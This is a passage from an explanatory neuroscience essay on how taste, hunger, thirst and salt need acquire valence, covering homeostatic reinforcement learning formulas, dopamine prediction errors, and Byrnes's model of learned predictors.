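The same mice that had lost their preferences could still tell the tastes apart. In one test, a mouse sampled a drop from a central spout, then went to one side if it was sweet and to the other if it was bitter or plain water. Trained mice got more than 90% of trials right, and four of them did as well with the amygdala silenced as before. Eight mice also passed a test in which they had to lick after bitter and hold back after sweet, the reverse of their natural inclination.

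The groups were small, and the result for light in the bitter field comes from only three mice. But the two kinds of test agree, and something similar happens in fruit flies, which have no cortex. *From perception to valence* reports that silencing one pair of neurons impaired the flies' appetite for sweetness, although they could still distinguish sugar from plain agar.

These results are harder to reconcile with those from decerebrate rats, which rejected quinine without input from the amygdala. Wang and colleagues suggest that the brainstem produced the weak reactions that survived in their mice. The experiments also measured different things. A rat with quinine flowing into its mouth only has to get rid of it, whereas a mouse at a spout has to choose whether to lick again, and a thirsty mouse has a strong reason to continue. The amygdala may be necessary for that choice but not for the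 movements that reject quinine. Filming the mouths of mice while their amygdala is silenced would help settle this.

The amygdala may also help tastes act as rewards and punishments. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes an experiment in which mice had to learn when to lick, with sucrose as the reward and quinine as the punishment. Blocking the output from the insula to the central amygdala impaired their learning. Wang and colleagues silenced the amygdala only after their mice had learned the task, which may be why performance didn't suffer.

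### How the forebrain controls the brainstem's taste neurons

Signals about taste also travel down from the forebrain. To study them, Jin, Fishman and colleagues first looked for sweet and bitter neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract (*Top-Down Control of Sweet and Bitter Taste in the Mammalian Brain*, 2021). Neurons that make the protein somatostatin responded to bitter tastes, and neurons that make calbindin 2 responded to sweet ones. Mice without the somatostatin neurons readily drank very concentrated quinine but still avoided sour liquids. Mice without the calbindin 2 neurons lost their preference for sweeteners. When light activated either group of neurons, trained mice reported the matching taste.

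The division is probably less tidy than this. In *Somatostatin neurons in the rostral nucleus of the solitary tract are functionally heterogeneous*, Kalyanasundar, Klimovich and Travers (2026) found that most somatostatin neurons responded best to bitter, but many others responded to different tastes. The experiments that removed neurons also do not show where valence arises, because losing these neurons deprives every later stage of its signal.

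Jin and colleagues also tested mixtures of sweet and bitter. A mouse usually refuses a sweet drink that contains enough bitter quinine. In the medulla, bitterness greatly weakened the response of the sweet neurons, while sweetness had no significant effect on the bitter ones. Activating the bitter field of the cortex weakened the sweet response too, and strengthened the bitter one.

The cortex produces these two effects by different routes. Its fibres directly excited 28 of the 77 bitter neurons recorded in slices of brainstem, but they hardly ever reached the sweet neurons. The central amygdala, which the bitter field activates, inhibits those. Stimulating fibres from the central amygdala inhibited all 11 sweet neurons tested, and silencing the central amygdala made mice drink much more of the mixture. A bitter signal that has reached the cortex can therefore return to the medulla and suppress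 the sweet signal where it enters the brain. This would help an animal reject food containing both sugar and poison.

The cortex seems to influence rats' reactions to taste as well. *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior depends on single-trial ensemble dynamics* describes recordings from rats' jaw muscles while light silenced their gustatory cortex for 0.5 or 2.5 seconds. The effect of the silencing on taste behavior depended on what the cortical neurons were doing in that trial.

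None of this explains the thalamic rats. They had presumably lost the central amygdala along with the cortex, and losing that source of inhibition should have made them more willing to accept sugar. Some other structure must have been pushing their brainstem to reject it.

### Are there separate sweet and bitter fields?

Zuker's laboratory interprets its results in terms of "labelled lines", in which separate neurons carry each taste from the tongue to the cortex. Other researchers doubt that the lines are so separate. *Recognizing Taste* (2019) notes that even in the earliest recordings from single taste fibres, some fibres responded to one taste and others to several.

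The cortical map is also disputed. *Mapping Fos-immunoreactive neurons activated by intra-oral infusion of quinine, sucrose or water* surveyed the mouse brain using c-Fos, a marker of recent neural activity. The gustatory cortex and four parts of the amygdala responded about equally to quinine and sucrose. This is evidence against a simple division into sweet and bitter areas, but it isn't decisive. An area with similar totals for both tastes could still contain separate patches for each, and c-Fos doesn't always match electrical recordings.

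Some of the laboratory's data are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues also used a virus to make neurons between the two fields light-sensitive in 14 mice. Light modestly increased licking in six mice, made no difference in three and somewhat reduced licking in five. The researchers think the results varied because the virus had spread into one field or the other. A gradual change from the front of the insula to the back, with no clear border, could produce the same mixture.

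Stimulating the front and back of the insula has opposite effects on behaviour, but this doesn't require separate sweet and bitter areas. Sweet and bitter neurons might be mixed throughout the insula, with the front and back differing mainly in where they send their fibres. Mice would then find light stimulation of the front attractive without tasting sweetness. The best evidence against this is the salty-water test, in which mice distinguished activation of the front from another taste they liked. The evidence that the front and back differ in function is therefore strong, and stronger than the evidence for two sharply separated fields.

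### Does the cortex carry innate valence?

The findings in decerebrate rats fit Byrnes's division of the brain well, since he assigns the Steering Subsystem's taste processing to the medulla. *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons in the medial septum* cites studies suggesting that attractive and aversive tastes also activate different neurons in the parabrachial nucleus. Some parabrachial neurons send fibres to the hypothalamus. Tokita, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Activation of lateral hypothalamus-projecting parabrachial neurons by intraorally delivered gustatory stimuli*, found that parabrachial activity differed most between sucrose and quinine. The brainstem could therefore signal to the hypothalamus whether a taste is good or bad without input from the cortex.

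The mice without TRPM5 are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. He expects the cortex to do nothing useful until it has learned, even if its wiring plan is innate. Yet in these mice, activating a patch of cortex that had never received a sweet or bitter signal from the tongue produced the appropriate behaviour.

The cortex may only identify the taste, while something downstream judges it. The mice that recognised tastes without preferring any of them are evidence for this. But the downstream circuit would still have to distinguish the cortical neurons that represent bitter from the others before any learning.

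Alternatively, these mice may have learned from something other than taste. A mouse that can't taste sugar still absorbs its calories, and the insula also monitors the state of the body, so the back of the insula might have become associated with illness and the front with being fed. Peng and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measured only licking in these mice, and a general sense that something is good or bad could also change licking.

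Taste seems more likely to be a special case. There are only a few basic tastes, and each has its own receptor cells at the start of a fixed pathway. The genome could direct bitter signals to a particular part of the insula, and fibres from there to the central amygdala, without the cortex learning anything. It couldn't do the same for hawks, because no receptor cell responds only to hawks. If taste is a special case, Byrnes is wrong about at least part of the taste cortex but could still be right about the areas that learn to recognise objects.

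## Hunger, thirst and salt: valence that depends on the body

The same taste can be good at one time and bad at another. Even the decerebrate rats were less choosy when short of food, and intact animals adjust their reactions much more. They normally avoid very salty water but may seek it out when they are short of salt, as Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) note in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations*. The tongue detects the same salt both times, so the evaluation must also depend on what the body lacks.

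### How the brain measures need

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and become active when the body is short of energy. They respond to hormones and nutrients in the blood. Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, excites them, while insulin and leptin, a hormone from fat, inhibit them. The review *Obesity* explains that fasting lowers leptin and insulin, which lets the neurons fire. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when experimenters switch these neurons on, and mice without them stop eating. Neighbouring POMC neurons become active when energy is plentiful, and they reduce eating.

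The main sensors for thirst are in the lamina terminalis, a thin sheet of tissue at the front of the hypothalamus. It contains three linked groups of neurons. Two of them, including the subfornical organ, can directly detect that the blood has become too concentrated because they lack the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood away from brain tissue. The subfornical organ sends signals to the third group, the median preoptic nucleus, where certain neurons are essential for combining these signals, according to Augustine, Gokce and colleagues.

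An animal can be short of fluid in two ways. If it loses only water, its blood becomes concentrated and it looks for pure water. If it loses blood or other body fluid, it also needs minerals, and looks for water and salt, so a single signal for "thirsty" would not be enough to guide it.

### Switching thirst on and off

Oka and colleagues deprived mice of water for 48 hours and found that about 30% of the neurons in the subfornical organ had become active, nearly all of them excitatory. They then made the excitatory neurons sensitive to light in other mice. These mice had already drunk as much as they wanted, but in more than 90% of trials they went to the water and drank when the light came on, then stopped within a few seconds of it going off. When the light alternated between 30 seconds on and 30 seconds off, mice drank nearly 8% of their body weight in 15 minutes, about as much as mice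 that had gone 48 hours without water.

The light made the mice want water and little else. They ignored honey, glycerol and mineral oil, and didn't start eating. They drank water with a little sugar or salt in it, but refused bitter or very salty water. Thirst evidently raises the value of water without switching off the circuits that reject bad tastes.

Activating a different, inhibitory group of neurons in the subfornical organ had the opposite effect. Licking in thirsty mice fell by more than 80%, even if they were already drinking when the light came on. The light did not stop hungry mice from drinking sugar solution or salt-deprived mice from drinking salty water, so it seems to have removed thirst without affecting hunger or the need for salt.

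### Neurons that respond before the body does

A thirsty person can feel satisfied after gulping water for several seconds, although the blood usually takes about 10 to 15 minutes to rehydrate, as Oka explains in Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Neural Circuits Governing Thirst*. Anyone who kept drinking until then would drink far too much. The brain must therefore have some earlier sign that enough water is on its way.

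Hunger involves even earlier signs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded from AgRP neurons in awake mice, using an optical fibre to pick up light from a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71% within five minutes. The signal began to fall as soon as the researchers put a food pellet in the cage, though they had expected it to fall gradually as the mice ate. In mice that had fasted overnight, the signal had fallen by 37% after five minutes, and on average 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had little effect, as did ordinary food when the mice weren't hungry.

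The response also depended on what the food was and whether the mouse could get it. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice, and by 24% even in mice that had eaten freely. When mice could see and smell the peanut butter but not eat it, the signal still fell by 39% within two minutes. Smell alone had a weaker effect, which disappeared within eight minutes. If the experimenters took a pellet away before the mouse could eat much of it, the neurons gradually became active again.

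Thirst neurons also respond early. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues found in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (2016) that the subfornical organ combines signals from the mouth during eating and drinking with information about the blood to predict how a meal or a drink will change the body's fluid balance. This may help explain why people like to drink with meals. The mouth's signals can mislead, since cooling a mouse's mouth quieted these neurons as effectively as cold water did, according to the Kavli Foundation's *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study*.

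The hypothalamus therefore receives predictions, followed by measurements that can correct them. Nutrients in the gut keep AgRP neuron activity low after a mouse has eaten, and leptin adjusts it over hours. If no food reaches the gut, the early drop in activity doesn't last.

Some of these predictions may be innate. Cooling the mouth reduces thirst, and this needn't be learned, because most cool things that touch a mouse's tongue are water. The response to food is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues saw it the first time they tested each mouse, but the mice had already eaten pellets and had met peanut butter in their home cages. Chocolate is a better test because it was new to them. AgRP activity fell the first time they encountered it, with a time constant of 40 seconds, and experience had shortened this to 17 seconds by the fourth. The mice may have had an innate response to something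 in the smell of chocolate, or they may have generalised from foods they knew.

*Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons* (Garfield, Shah and colleagues, 2016) identifies a highly selective inhibitory input to the AgRP neurons, which could be part of the route by which learned predictions enter the hypothalamus. In Byrnes's division of the brain, an input like this would let the parts that learn signal to the innate circuits what is about to happen. The AgRP neurons would need only a signal that food is close, and the rest of the brain could learn to recognise foods such as peanut butter and send that signal.

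### Is hunger itself unpleasant?

AgRP neurons make mice eat. They might do this by making food more attractive, or by putting the animal in a bad state that eating ends. To find out which, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether mice come to like or dislike things they encounter while the neurons are active.

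In the first test, well-fed mice ate two flavours of a gel with no nutritional value. Light switched on their AgRP neurons while they ate one flavour but not the other. Compared with six control mice, these eight mice came to like the flavour paired with the light less than before. The light did not seem to make them ill, because mice that received the light after tasting saccharin did not learn to avoid saccharin. In the reverse test, a drug silenced the neurons in hungry mice, and these mice came to prefer the flavour they had eaten while the neurons were silent.

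Place preference tests gave similar results without any food in the chamber. Hungry mice spent more time on the side where the drug had silenced their AgRP neurons, but well-fed mice did not, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve. In another version, light activated the neurons whenever a well-fed mouse entered one side of the chamber. Over seven sessions, the mice came to avoid that side.

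The valence seems to be weak, though. Mice avoid AgRP activity in some tests, but when the experimenters confined them to one side with the light on, they developed no reliable dislike of it. Nor would they work to switch the neurons off by pressing a lever or poking their noses into a hole, as animals will to escape an electric shock.

Betley and colleagues also tested how hard mice would work for food by training them to press a lever for pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. Hungry mice kept pressing at a steady rate through 15 sessions. Well-fed mice with their AgRP neurons switched on pressed just as much at first, but almost stopped by the end. They still ate plenty when they could get food without working for it. Probably the light kept the neurons active however much the mice ate, so the food never brought relief and the mice learned not to work hard for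 it. If the neurons worked only by making food more attractive, the mice should have kept pressing.

One problem with this account is that AgRP neurons normally go quiet when a mouse finds food, so relief from hunger should come before the meal and leave the mouse with little reason to eat. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice learn over time to eat the food they find because, if they don't, the neurons become active again and the bad state returns.

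*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes instead that AgRP neurons make food more rewarding through an effect that outlasts their firing. The researchers stimulated the neurons before food was available and stopped before the mice ate, which is closer to what happens in nature. Mice came to prefer foods they had eaten after this stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat the food later. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) links the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that AgRP neurons also release.

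*Obesity* calls the question controversial and suggests that the answer may depend on whether food is available. That would reconcile the experiments fairly well. A mouse searching for food has active AgRP neurons and is in a mildly bad state, which it can learn to avoid. Once it finds food, the neurons become less active, but their lingering effect makes the meal more rewarding. Both effects would push a hungry mouse towards eating.

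Thirst may work more simply. Betley and colleagues found that mice also learned to avoid cues paired with activating thirst neurons, and *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* argues that mice drink to end a bad state. Oka and colleagues' results fit this, because activating thirst neurons had no lasting effect in their experiments. If the light that activated the neurons went off even a few seconds before the water arrived, the mice didn't drink.

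### Wanting salt for the first time

All these mice had been hungry and thirsty before, so they could have learned what food and water do for them. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested a need that was new to its rats, salt deficiency. The rats first learned to avoid a lever that appeared shortly before they received a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The experimenters then used drugs to make them salt-deficient. When the lever appeared again, the rats approached it at once, before they had tasted the salt in their new condition.

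A stored value can't explain this. The simplest value function is a number V for each cue, which the agent corrects after every outcome:

V becomes V + α(R − V)

Here R is the reward that followed the cue, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If each squirt of salty water has a reward of −10, V for the lever will be close to −10 after enough squirts. Making the rat salt-deficient changes the reward from the next squirt, but V changes only after that squirt arrives. When the lever first reappears, V is still about −10, so the rat should stay away.

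The agent could keep a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state. This would work for hunger, which every rat has experienced many times, but these rats had never encountered the lever while salt-deficient. If they had generalised from the most similar situation they knew, they would have used the negative value they had learned for the lever when they had enough salt.

The rats must therefore have learned that the lever predicts salt, and then worked out how good salt would be in their present condition. Nothing in their experience could have taught them that salt is good for a deficient body, so that knowledge was probably innate. A circuit that measures salt need could connect directly to the fixed pathway for saltiness. The lever would then only have to activate a prediction of saltiness, which the innate circuit would evaluate. The behaviour doesn't show where in the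 brain the learned prediction and the innate evaluation are combined, but it rules out the possibility that the rats remembered only how good or bad each cue had been.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula for how reward depends on the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory, and since Gutkin helped to invent it, theirs is a sympathetic account. The theory starts from a list of quantities that the body needs to regulate, such as energy, water, salt and temperature. Each has a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

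D = (|h₁* − h₁|ᵐ + |h₂* − h₂|ᵐ + …)^(1/n)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point, and the exponents m and n determine the shape of the function. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

With m = 2 and n = 1, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance from the set point. Whether eating two units of food is good or bad, and by how much, then depends on the state of the body. If an animal starts 10 units short, its drive falls from 10² = 100 to 8² = 64, so the reward is 36. If it starts 4 units short, its drive falls from 16 to 4, and the reward is 12. If it has no deficit, the food pushes it two units past the set point, so its drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4.

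If the exponents m and n are both 2, which gives ordinary distance, the drive for a single need is the size of the deficit. Two units of food then give a reward of 2 whether the deficit is 10 or 4, so greater hunger doesn't make food more rewarding. Squaring the distance fixes this, but thirst then has no effect on the reward from food, because it adds the same amount to the drive before and after a meal. Yoshida and colleagues therefore prefer m > n > 1. With m = 4 and n = 2, for example, an animal that is 10 units short of food and has no other need gets a reward of 36 from two units of food. If it is also 10 units short of water, it gets only about 23. So one need can reduce the value of satisfying another, an effect that experimenters have seen in animals.

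An agent might seem able to profit from this kind of reward by starving itself and then enjoying a feast. It can't, because going from no deficit to a deficit of 10 costs 100, and eating its way back earns the same 100. The same cancellation creates another problem, however. An animal that starts with a deficit of 10 earns 100 in total by the time it reaches its set point, whether it eats straight away or stays hungry for a week. The theory deals with this by discounting future rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For an animal that ends at its set point, the sums then work out as follows:

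total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so an agent can get more reward only by keeping its drive lower along the way. An agent that maximises reward therefore keeps its body as close to its set points as it can, with more weight on the near future. Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term disappears and every route gives the same total reward.

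Agents that learn from this reward can also prepare for a disturbance before it happens. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rang before a drop in body temperature. The simulated animal learned to start shivering at the bell, which briefly warmed it above its set point but kept it closer to the set point after the drop.

### Where the formula falls short

Betley and colleagues' lever-pressing experiment fits the formula well if AgRP activity represents the drive. Under the formula, food that can't reduce the drive gives no reward, and the mice gradually stopped working for such food. Chen and colleagues' recordings fit less well. The theory bases the drive on the body's actual state and attributes anticipation to learning, but in mice the neurons that seem to represent the drive change their activity before the body's state changes. To match this, D would have to depend at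 least partly on a forecast of the body's state, and the brain would have to correct the forecast when a meal fails to arrive.

A related difficulty is that a sip of water or a bite of food can be rewarding long before it changes the blood. Yoshida and colleagues describe an extension in which a food's taste predicts its effect on the body, through a link that may be innate or learned. This accounts for the timing, but it doesn't obviously explain why animals eat very palatable food when they aren't hungry. When the deficit is zero, the formula gives any food a negative value, so a taste that correctly predicted the food's effect would be unpleasant. Perhaps the set point for energy is higher than a full stomach suggests, because stored fat was useful to the animal's ancestors, or perhaps some tastes are rewarding whatever the body needs.

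The theory also doesn't explain where the set points come from or how they move. Yoshida and colleagues mention a broader version in which the body adjusts them, but point out that some apparent changes don't need it. A fever, for instance, takes body temperature away from its usual level but helps to clear an infection, so an agent that looks far enough ahead might accept the fever without any change of set point. An observer may therefore find it hard to tell a moving set point from a long-term plan, which makes the theory harder to test.

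The formula also doesn't explain the salt experiment by itself. It gives the right change of sign, since with squared distance, five units of salt are worth −25 to a rat that has enough and +75 to one that is 10 units short. But this is the reward for receiving the salt, and the rats approached the lever before they received any. Most work on the theory uses agents that learn values by trial and error and have no model of their bodies or the outside world. Such an agent would have to taste the salt while deficient before it could learn to approach the lever. Yoshida and colleagues also discuss agents that know how their own bodies change but have to learn about the outside world. Once an agent of this kind had learned that the lever predicts salt, it could apply the formula in advance and behave as the rats did.

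Having several needs also makes exploration harder. An animal that has found water still has to look for food, and it gets thirsty again while it looks. Whether it should return to the water or keep searching depends on how thirsty and hungry it is. Standard methods for balancing exploration against safe choices would need changes to handle rewards that shift with the state of the body.

The needs in the formula are mostly physical, but some researchers add others, such as the need for company, which may have its own set point. Yoshida and colleagues see a challenge to the theory in findings that hunger also changes how animals treat one another, including how they care for their young. They speculate that the theory can account for this by treating social and bodily needs as parts of the same drive.

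## How a built-in reward trains learned preferences

A hungry person who walks to a bakery for cake relies on knowledge that no innate circuit contains, such as where the bakery is and when it opens. Innate taste circuits can judge the cake only once it is in the mouth. For that judgement to influence the walk, the brain has to learn to predict it from earlier cues.

The simplest account of this learning is still the rule that V becomes V + α(R − V), even though it failed to explain the salt-deficient rats. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received (R) minus the reward predicted (V).

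Suppose someone tries a new kind of cake that gives a reward of 10 when they are hungry. The learning rate α is 0.5, and the predicted value starts at 0. The person eats the first three cakes while hungry and the fourth after a large lunch, when the cake gives no reward.

| Cake | Predicted value before | Reward | Prediction error | Predicted value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, hungry | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
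| Second, hungry | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third, hungry | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Fourth, not hungry | 8.75 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.375 |

The first three cakes are equally rewarding, but the error halves each time because there is less left to learn. The fourth cake cuts the predicted value in half, so the prediction will be much too low when the person is next hungry. It will take two more cakes to bring it back to about 8.6. A single predicted value for cake can't be accurate both when the person is hungry and when they are full.

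Learning depends on prediction errors, even when a cue and a reward reliably occur together. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin showed this in rats in the late 1960s. Once a rat had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, Kamin added a second cue alongside the first. The rat learned nothing about the second cue, because the first already predicted the outcome and left no error. Psychologists call this blocking.

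The rule above only changes the value of a cue that comes just before a reward. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to chains of events, in a method called temporal difference learning:

error = R + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the predicted value of the present situation, V(next) is that of the next one, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Suppose that after the third cake the person smells the bakery from the street for the first time. The smell gives no reward and has no value yet, but it leads to a cake with a predicted value of 8.75. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 8.75 − 0 = 8.75, and the value of the smell rises to 4.375. With more visits, the street where the smell begins also gains value, which can lead the person to choose that street even though the reward comes only with eating.

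### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that midbrain dopamine neurons signal this error. Their evidence came from recordings in macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa's summary, 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, arrived unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, although neurons that simply registered reward would have responded to it.

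Later experiments changed the activity of dopamine neurons directly and showed that dopamine can cause learning, not merely accompany it. In one blocking experiment, researchers used light to activate these neurons in rats, and the rats then learned about the second cue as well. Briefly inhibiting the neurons had the same effect on learning as a disappointing outcome.

The recordings are also relevant to the problem with the fourth cake. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the dopamine response to a reward falls immediately when experimenters make that reward less desirable. The simple rule can't produce this change, just as it couldn't produce the behaviour of the salt-deficient rats, so the brain evidently has some faster way to adjust its predictions to the state of the body.

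In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem gives juice or cake its value in the first place. None of the above explains how it does this.

### Dopamine signals for threat and movement

Dopamine neurons differ in the genes they express, their activity and the regions they reach, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error. The match is best in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory did not predict. Theorists can explain this rise by assuming that value increases more and more steeply as the reward gets closer. Other findings require larger changes to the theory. For example, some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, even though the error in predicted value should be close to zero.

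Dopamine responses to threat vary. Cues for something unpleasant usually lower dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports that introducing something new can reverse this response. Successfully avoiding a threat can raise dopamine. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* compares this increase, which occurs when avoidance goes better than expected, to the increase after an unexpectedly good reward. This would fit the original theory if relief counts as a reward. A rival proposal is that dopamine signals salience, meaning how much an event matters, whether good or bad.

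The clearest example of a different teaching signal is a dopamine signal that tracks movement. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one side after high-pitched sounds and to the other after low-pitched ones. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine tracked reward. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than usual. This movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when white noise replaced one of the sounds, so that the mice were making a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound.

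Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. When they stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum after a particular sound and movement, mice became more likely to repeat that movement. A signal like this could turn repeated actions into habits, but in the researchers' model it can't teach the mouse which actions earn rewards. The mouse also needs a reward prediction error to learn to make the correct movement often enough for the habit to be useful.

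*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is also critical to learning about non-rewarding events, which is difficult to explain if dopamine signals only errors in value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either substantially improve the original theory or abandon it. Many laboratories have replicated the finding that the activity of some dopamine neurons resembles a reward prediction error in simple tasks, so this finding is much more secure than the theory. It is enough to show how an innate reward could train a learned preference.

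### Monkeys without a primary visual cortex

Dopamine neurons receive no direct input from the eye, so signals about a visual cue must reach them through other structures. *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons* (Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the superior colliculus could relay these signals. The study used three macaques that had blindsight in one half of the visual field after surgeons removed the primary visual cortex on the opposite side.

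The monkeys looked at the center of a screen while a spot appeared above or below it in the affected half. One position predicted 0.17 ml of juice, and the other predicted 0.06 ml after a longer wait. After 12 days of training, with about 200 trials a day, two monkeys licked more in anticipation of the large reward. They did this about as well as when the spots appeared in the intact half. When the experimenters swapped the positions, the monkeys gradually changed their licking to match.

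Takakuwa and colleagues then recorded from 24 neurons that had the electrical signature of dopamine neurons. These neurons responded more strongly to the spot that predicted the large reward. The difference emerged 122 milliseconds after the spot appeared, compared with 112 milliseconds in the intact half.

Next, the researchers used a drug to silence the part of the colliculus that mapped the position of the large-reward spot. The monkeys no longer licked more for the large reward. In the five dopamine neurons that the team followed throughout, the response to the spot almost disappeared. Most of these neurons began to respond to the juice, as they should if they signal prediction errors and the juice was now a surprise.

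The experiment shows that a visual cue can come to predict reward and drive dopamine neurons without the primary visual cortex. When that cortex is missing, the response depends on the colliculus. Five neurons is a small sample, but the changes in licking were consistent across 13 sessions.

It is unclear whether the colliculus signals to dopamine neurons through its direct connection or through another nucleus in the brainstem. Every cue in the experiment predicted juice, so the neurons might have been signalling salience, and testing this would require unpleasant outcomes too. A later paper from the same laboratory describes the 2017 results as independent of any cortical involvement, but removing the primary visual cortex can't show this, because the rest of the visual cortex was intact and can receive signals from the colliculus through the thalamus.

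The later paper, *Cortical visual processing evokes short-latency reward-predicting cue responses* (Takakuwa, Redgrave and Isa, 2018), tested the other route. This time the spots appeared in the intact half of the visual field, and the experimenters silenced the colliculus that served it. The monkeys still licked in anticipation, and the responses of nine dopamine neurons to the large-reward spot didn't change reliably. The responses began after 100 milliseconds instead of 85, but this difference could have been due to chance. Either route can evidently carry the cue signal to the dopamine neurons when the other is disabled, but the results don't show how much each contributes in a healthy monkey.

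The cues in these experiments were also very simple. The colliculus can tell an upper spot from a lower one, but Takakuwa and colleagues note that subcortical vision can't make complex discriminations. Recognising a cake in a shop window probably requires the cortex.

A cue in the affected half of the visual field can even train a new action. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys moved their eyes around a blank screen to search for a hidden area. When they found it, a cue appeared that predicted reward. They learned to find the area even when they could see this cue only with blindsight, although they searched less efficiently than they could have.

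### Learning inside the colliculus

If the colliculus can pass on a learned prediction, the learning might happen there or elsewhere. In *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli*, Zhang, Dufour and colleagues (2026) paired a flash of light 60 times with electrical stimulation of the dopamine region in rats. The deep layers of the colliculus gradually responded more to the flash, with a peak about 75 milliseconds after it. The response grew most when the stimulation came one second after the flash. It did not grow in the same way when the stimulation came before the flash or three seconds after it. The response faded again when the flash appeared without the stimulation.

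A drug that blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the colliculus prevented this growth. In three mice, the flash also released only about a quarter of the usual amount of dopamine in the striatum after the drug, while direct stimulation of the dopamine region released about as much as before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dopamine released by a reward strengthens the colliculus's response to the cue, which then drives dopamine neurons by itself.

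Most of the animals were under anaesthetic, although four freely moving rats showed a similar change in the colliculus. The experiments also used electrical stimulation in place of a natural reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the colliculus may contribute only to the first part of the dopamine response, which reflects novelty.

The result complicates Byrnes's division of the brain, because linking an arbitrary flash to a reward is the sort of learning he assigns to the Learning Subsystem. If it holds in awake animals with natural rewards, the Steering Subsystem does some of this learning too, at least for simple cues.

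### Byrnes's learned predictors

People can enjoy the thought of cake when there is no cake to see or smell. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that areas such as the amygdala and striatum contain learned predictors. Each predictor takes activity in the cortex as input and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as salivation.

When someone bites into a cake, the hypothalamus and brainstem react to the taste. Each predictor compares its forecast with this actual reaction and adjusts its connections from the cortex to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the cortical neurons that are usually active just before the sweet taste will drive the forecast. The genome doesn't need to specify in advance which neurons these are.

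When the person later thinks about cake, some of the same neurons become active, so the predictors forecast the same reactions. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive these forecasts. They can act on them until better information arrives, and can overrule them if no cake appears. If the person is hungry, the thought gets a positive valence. Byrnes argues that the brain tends to keep such thoughts and drop those with a negative valence, so a plan that includes cake has an advantage over one that doesn't. The thought of cake feels good in this behavioural sense.

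This proposal explains the fourth cake example better than a single stored value does. The predictors can keep forecasting sweetness while the hypothalamus gives that forecast less weight after lunch. The same arrangement would explain why the salt-deficient rats approached the lever before tasting any salt. Byrnes also uses these predictors to explain social drives.

In the comments on his post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes gives the example of a school report full of A+ grades. Opening it is rewarding, but the superior colliculus can't read English, so the reward must depend on what the cortex has learned. If reward also trained the parts of the cortex that read the report, they could learn to see an A+ whatever was on the page, a form of wishful thinking. Byrnes therefore thinks that the sensory cortex learns by predicting its input, while reward trains the frontal lobe,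 which directs actions and attention. He has since warned readers not to assume that he still agrees with everything in the post.

One reader objected that programs can learn to play Atari video games from the score alone, and that their visual processing improves along with everything else. Byrnes replied that the score comes from the game, so the program can't raise it by misreading the screen. He added that a program with false beliefs loses and starts again, whereas an animal may die. These differences are real, but they don't show that brains have solved the problem the way he suggests. Some experiments have found reward-related activity even in the primary visual cortex, which Byrnes attributes to attention.

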